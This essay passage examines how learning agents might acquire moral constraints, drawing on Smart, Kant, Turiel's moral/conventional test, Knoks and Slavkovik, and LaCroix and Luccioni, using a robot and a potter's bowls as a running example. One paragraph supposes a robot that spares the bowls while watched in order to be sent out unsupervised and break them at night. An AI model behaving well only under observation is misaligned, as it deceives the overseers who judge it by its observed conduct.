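Rule-consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good, even if breaking them would do slightly more good in that case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* gives the example of a murder that does slightly more good than any other available act. Smart's theory implies that such a murder isn't wrong, which is hard to accept.

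In the same entry, a rule's consequences include the burden of teaching it. Suppose a simple code would bring benefits of n and teaching it would subtract 1, while a more complicated code would bring n + 5 and teaching it would subtract 7. The simple code has the higher net benefit, n − 1 against n − 2. A robot's owner could use this argument to choose "never damage people's things without their permission" over a version with forty exceptions.

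But Smart could accept this as advice about which rules to teach and still hold that breaking them is right whenever it does more good. Critics add that rule-consequentialism is incoherent, because it aims at the most good but requires people to follow a rule even when breaking it would do more. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Utilitarianism* (Rajczi 2016) reports that many philosophers long thought this objection decisive, but that their position has become less secure since Brad Hooker offered a new reply. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* quotes Hooker as saying that most philosophers consider the theory a lost cause once it starts from an overarching commitment to maximise the good. Its defenders therefore have reason to do without that commitment.

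Both sides would train the robot to follow much the same rules in ordinary cases. They disagree about what it should do when it correctly concludes that breaking a rule would help.

### Acts that are wrong whatever follows

Deontologists deny that rules get their authority from their consequences. In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) explains that deontology judges an act by whether it conforms to rules, whatever the consequences. For Kant, pushing the heavy man off the footbridge is wrong, even to save five people, because it treats him as a means of stopping the trolley. Experience can show an agent that pushing people tends to injure them. But if pushing the man is wrong even when it does the most good, the injuries that such acts usually cause are at best a sign of which acts to be wary of.

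Could an agent that learns from outcomes acquire a constraint that holds even when violating it would do more good? The bowls can stand in for something more serious. In one case, a shelf is about to fall, and the robot can save five bowls only by driving over another to reach the shelf. In a second case, the robot's brakes are failing, and it will roll into five bowls tomorrow unless it drives over one today to reach the repair bench. We can compare a robot that loses 10 points for every broken bowl, one that loses 10 points only for each bowl it breaks itself, and one whose supervisor removes every action that breaks a bowl.

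| Robot | Shelf about to fall | Brakes failing |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised for every breakage | Breaks one (−10 instead of −50) | Breaks one (−10 instead of −50) |
| Penalised for its own breakages | Breaks none (0 instead of −10) | Breaks one (−10 instead of −50) |
| Supervisor forbids breaking | Breaks none | Breaks none today |

The robot with the penalty for its own breakages has acquired a limited constraint. It won't break a bowl to stop the shelf from breaking more, but it will break one to avoid breaking more itself. Many deontologists would also forbid the second trade. A learner that adds up its penalties can't follow their view in general, because five similar violations add up to a larger penalty than one unless it discounts the later ones heavily.

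A model-free robot might refuse both trades at first, because driving over bowls has a low stored value. But if its state includes the falling shelf and its reward counts every breakage, a few exploratory trips will teach it that the sacrifice brings more reward than refusing. An agent trained on outcomes will therefore keep refusing to do good by forbidden means only if someone penalises the act separately from its results or forbids it outright.

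Smart thought such a decision would be a mistake. In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, he argued that any deontological system must in some possible cases require people to allow misery they could have avoided. The robot that lets five bowls fall illustrates his objection. Deontologists accept that their constraints sometimes have this result, so the example is unlikely to change their minds.

### Would it still be wrong if the rule were gone?

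Psychologists have asked whether young children think some actions are wrong or merely punishable. According to Lawrence Kohlberg, children aged about two and a half to six understand wrong behaviour as little more than behaviour that people usually punish. Elliot Turiel disagreed, and from the 1970s on he and his collaborators tested whether children distinguish moral rules, such as a rule against hitting, from conventional ones, such as a rule against wearing pyjamas to school.

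The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains the method. The experimenter describes someone breaking a rule and asks the child several questions:

- Is the action wrong?
- Would it be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it?
- Would it be wrong at another school, or at another time?
- Why is it wrong?

Turiel counted a judgement as moral if the child thought the action would be wrong in other places too, whatever the authorities said. He expected children to explain such judgements by pointing to harm, injustice or someone's rights. In most early studies, children gave these answers about unprovoked hitting, stealing and destroying someone else's property. They thought chewing gum in class or calling the teacher by her first name would be fine if the rule changed. Most children made the distinction by age four, which is strong evidence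 against Kohlberg's account.

The same idea can be used to test the robot. Suppose it learns not to break the potter's bowls and to park facing the door, with a 10-point penalty for breaking either rule. The manager then announces that both rules have ended, switches off both penalties and gives the robot enough practice to learn that the penalties are gone. In a separate trial, also without penalties, the potter tells the robot that she wants the bowls smashed. Breaking the bowls or parking the other way always saves time.

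| What the robot has acquired | Manager ends the bowl rule | Manager ends the parking rule | Potter wants the bowls smashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of costs | Breaks bowls | Parks either way | Breaks bowls |
| A fixed habit or filter | Spares bowls | Faces the door | Spares bowls |
| A concern about damage to others | Spares bowls | Parks either way | Breaks bowls |

The agent has to distinguish the manager's permission from the potter's, because the bowls belong to the potter. If she consents, nobody loses anything they want to keep. Practice also matters, because the Q-learner that changed to the long route still had a stored value of 8.5 for the short one. If it takes the short route once while exploring and earns the full 16 points, that value rises to 12.25, above the long route's 10, and it goes back to breaking bowls. It would abandon the parking rule just as readily, since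 its table contains nothing that separates a moral rule from a conventional one.

A language model could probably answer Turiel's questions well because it has read how people answer them. The owner should therefore watch what the model makes the robot do rather than rely on what it writes about bowls.

Psychologists and philosophers dispute how much Turiel's test shows. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt objected that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of actions as moral matters than harm, injustice and violations of rights. In *The Definition of Morality*, a lecture recorded by Canal-U, the philosopher Stephen Stich argues that growing evidence contradicts Turiel's generalisations, and that the test therefore shows nothing interesting about how to define morality. Sackris's *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* surveys research that has led many people to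 doubt that moral judgement is a distinctive kind of judgement.

An article in the journal *Mind*, also called *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, keeps the distinction but draws it differently. It finds serious difficulties both in accounts based on the form of a principle and in accounts based on its content, and proposes to draw the distinction by the role that social practices play in grounding a judgement. On that proposal, property is an awkward example for the robot, because the potter's ownership of the bowls depends partly on social practices.

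These objections would undermine a claim that the robot has passed a test of morality itself. They are weaker against the narrower finding that its avoidance doesn't depend on the manager's rule or the penalty, which is what the owner needs to know. A moral pattern of answers or behaviour also doesn't make a judgement correct. A robot that treated every scuff on the floor as a serious wrong, whatever the manager said, would show the same independence from authority. The philosopher William Frankena distinguished two senses of "moral", one opposed to "non-moral" and the other to "immoral", and the test concerns only the first.

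### What a moral reward can represent

Turiel's test is based on outward behaviour, whereas Knoks and Slavkovik examine the learner's components and ask which of them we can meaningfully call right, wrong, good or bad. They draw on metanormative theory, which studies the basic concepts shared by morality, prudence and other areas where people judge actions.

They begin with a learner that has a single reward function, which they treat as representing the agent's self-interest. An action with a positive reward is good for the agent, at least locally. A locally bad action may still be good overall if it belongs to the best policy, the one that earns the most reward, as the first steps of a long detour do. Any action in that policy can therefore be called right for the agent. None of this concerns morality, because what is best for an agent can be morally bad.

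Knoks and Slavkovik therefore apply moral words only when the moral domain has its own reward function. An action is morally right if it belongs to the policy that does best on that function. If the designer adds the task and moral rewards together, the carrying robot's trip over the bowls scores 16 − 10 = 6 points, and we can't tell from that total whether the trip was morally acceptable. With separate totals, the trip scores 16 for the task and −10 for morality, so we can say that it was good for the delivery and morally bad.

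They also argue that even a separate moral reward is too simple if it is a single number. People usually have several reasons for and against the same action, and reasons of different kinds, such as promises and harms, can't always be added up. Their example is someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner but sees a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the promise still matters, which is why the person should apologise to the friend.

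Suppose the robot breaks a potter's bowl on its way to help an injured person, and the moral reward is +30 for the help and −10 for the bowl. On another day, it gives someone help worth +20 and breaks nothing. Both trips total +20, but the robot owes the potter an explanation only after the first. If it kept only the total, it would have no record of why it owed her one.

An agent that stores its reasons separately can also give better explanations. If the owner asks why the long route was right, a good answer is that the short one would have broken the potter's bowls. If she then asks why breaking them counts against a route, the answer has to come from a moral theory, and Mill and Kant would answer differently. The robot could answer the first question even if nobody had settled the second. An agent that stores only a total can explain little more than that it maximised its reward.

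Knoks and Slavkovik use these criteria to assess three approaches, including Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' later version of ethical embedding, which handles several values.

| Approach | Strength | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Abel and colleagues (a hidden true ethics) | The ethical reward gives moral words something to apply to | The agent learns only one of the morally best policies, and by accident; it has no goal besides acting morally |
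| Noothigattu and colleagues (Pac-Man) | The agent has a goal besides acting morally | The inferred rewards mix points with moral penalties, so there is no principled basis for calling the behaviour moral |
| Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (ranked values) | Several rewards can represent several kinds of moral reason | The ranking is the same in every situation; it counts the agent's own objective as an ethical value |

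They favour the last approach most, but object that a fixed ranking conflicts with how most philosophers think reasons work. The child's life outweighs the promised dinner, but in other situations keeping a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. They also object that the agent's own objective can rank above some ethical values, so training sometimes teaches the agent to do what is morally worse because it suits its task.

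These criteria are useful for finding out what a designer has represented, and Knoks and Slavkovik don't claim they should be decisive. The criteria make it fairly easy for behaviour to count as moral. A robot that keeps its penalties for breakages in a separate table meets the requirement of a separate moral reward, but it may still drive over the bowls once someone sets those penalties to zero.

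### Does the reason matter?

Metanormative theorists also use the category of fittingness, which concerns whether an agent responds to a situation in the way it calls for. Suppose two people each give money to Doctors Without Borders, one because people are dying and the other because most doctors have brown eyes. Both do the right thing, but as Knoks and Slavkovik explain, only the first person "gets things right". By this standard, the robot should take the long route because the bowls would otherwise break, not because it would otherwise lose points.

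The practical argument for this standard is that an agent's reason for acting determines what it does when circumstances change. The woman who supports the doctors because they have brown eyes will stop giving if she meets too many with blue eyes. A robot that avoids breaking bowls only because of the penalty will break them wherever nobody records breakages. Kant would go further and deny that this robot's conduct has moral worth, even if it never finds such a place.

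Bench-Capon takes the opposite view for engineering purposes. He calls an agent weakly ethical if its behaviour would count as ethical in a human being, whatever its motives or mental states. A deontological agent of this kind follows rules that its designer worked out, and it doesn't follow them for the sake of the moral law. He argues that we need ethical agents now and can build weakly ethical ones, while agents that reason ethically for themselves may be far off.

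Mill gives him some support. He thought that saving a drowning person is right whether the rescuer acts from duty or hopes for payment, and that the motive affects only what we should think of the rescuer. The clergyman J. Llewelyn Davies objected with the case of a tyrant who pulls his enemy from the sea in order to torture him. Mill replied that this is a different act, because the tyrant intends the rescue as the first step of something much worse than letting the man drown.

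Mill's reply can also apply to the robot. Suppose it spares the bowls while the owner watches during the day because it has learned that this gets it sent out unsupervised at night, when it can drive over them. Its daytime trips look the same as those of a robot that would spare the bowls at night too, but they are part of a plan that ends in broken bowls, so even someone who cares only about conduct has to care about the plan.

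If two robots would behave identically in every possible situation, which one had the better reason would matter for praise and blame but hardly for the safety of the bowls. In practice, an owner can observe only a few situations and has to guess how the robot would behave in the rest. Evidence about what the robot responds to improves that guess, so Bench-Capon's standard and the demand for right reasons lead to many of the same tests. The two standards still differ over what a robot that passes all of them has achieved.

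### Can a benchmark settle it?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* that no benchmark for ethics is possible. A benchmark combines a dataset with a way of scoring a model against it, so it needs correct answers to compare with the model's. If they are right, a developer can't find out whether an agent has learned that an action is wrong, or only that it is costly, by giving it a large set of moral questions and counting the correct answers.

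Their main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, such as passengers or pedestrians. A developer could score a car by how often it agrees with the average answer. But the answers describe what people say they want, which doesn't establish how the car ought to act. A developer that used this score to advertise its car as more ethical than a competitor's would be treating survey results as moral truth.

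Moral dilemmas are also a poor source of test questions. Philosophers use them to bring out conflicts between theories or intuitions, and LaCroix and Luccioni hold that dilemmas are designed to have no right answer. Counting a refusal to push the man off the footbridge as correct would assume that Kant is right about this case and the utilitarians are wrong, which is the point in dispute.

LaCroix and Luccioni argue more generally that anyone who claims to measure whether a system is ethical assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what people think. Some philosophers reject this view, holding either that moral claims express attitudes and can't be true or false, or that all such claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni object that researchers beg the question by taking realism for granted, though they don't claim that it is mistaken. They add that a benchmark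 would fail even if there were moral facts, because an agent in the open world will meet rare, high-stakes situations that no dataset includes. They recommend asking how well a system fits particular values, and saying whose values these are.

Their argument is convincing against a score presented as a measure of ethics as such. It is weaker against more limited tests. A developer can measure whether a robot damages things without permission, and describe the test as measuring only that, without taking a position on moral realism. Similarly, a low harm score in the Jiminy Cricket text adventure games shows only that an agent did few of the things the games' labellers counted as harmful. Rare situations are a problem for any safety test, but they are more a reason to distrust a high score than a reason not to test.

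The trials with the manager and the potter avoid part of the difficulty because they compare the robot's behaviour under different conditions, which does not require a list of correct answers to dilemmas. But someone still has to decide that the potter's permission should make a difference and the manager's should not.
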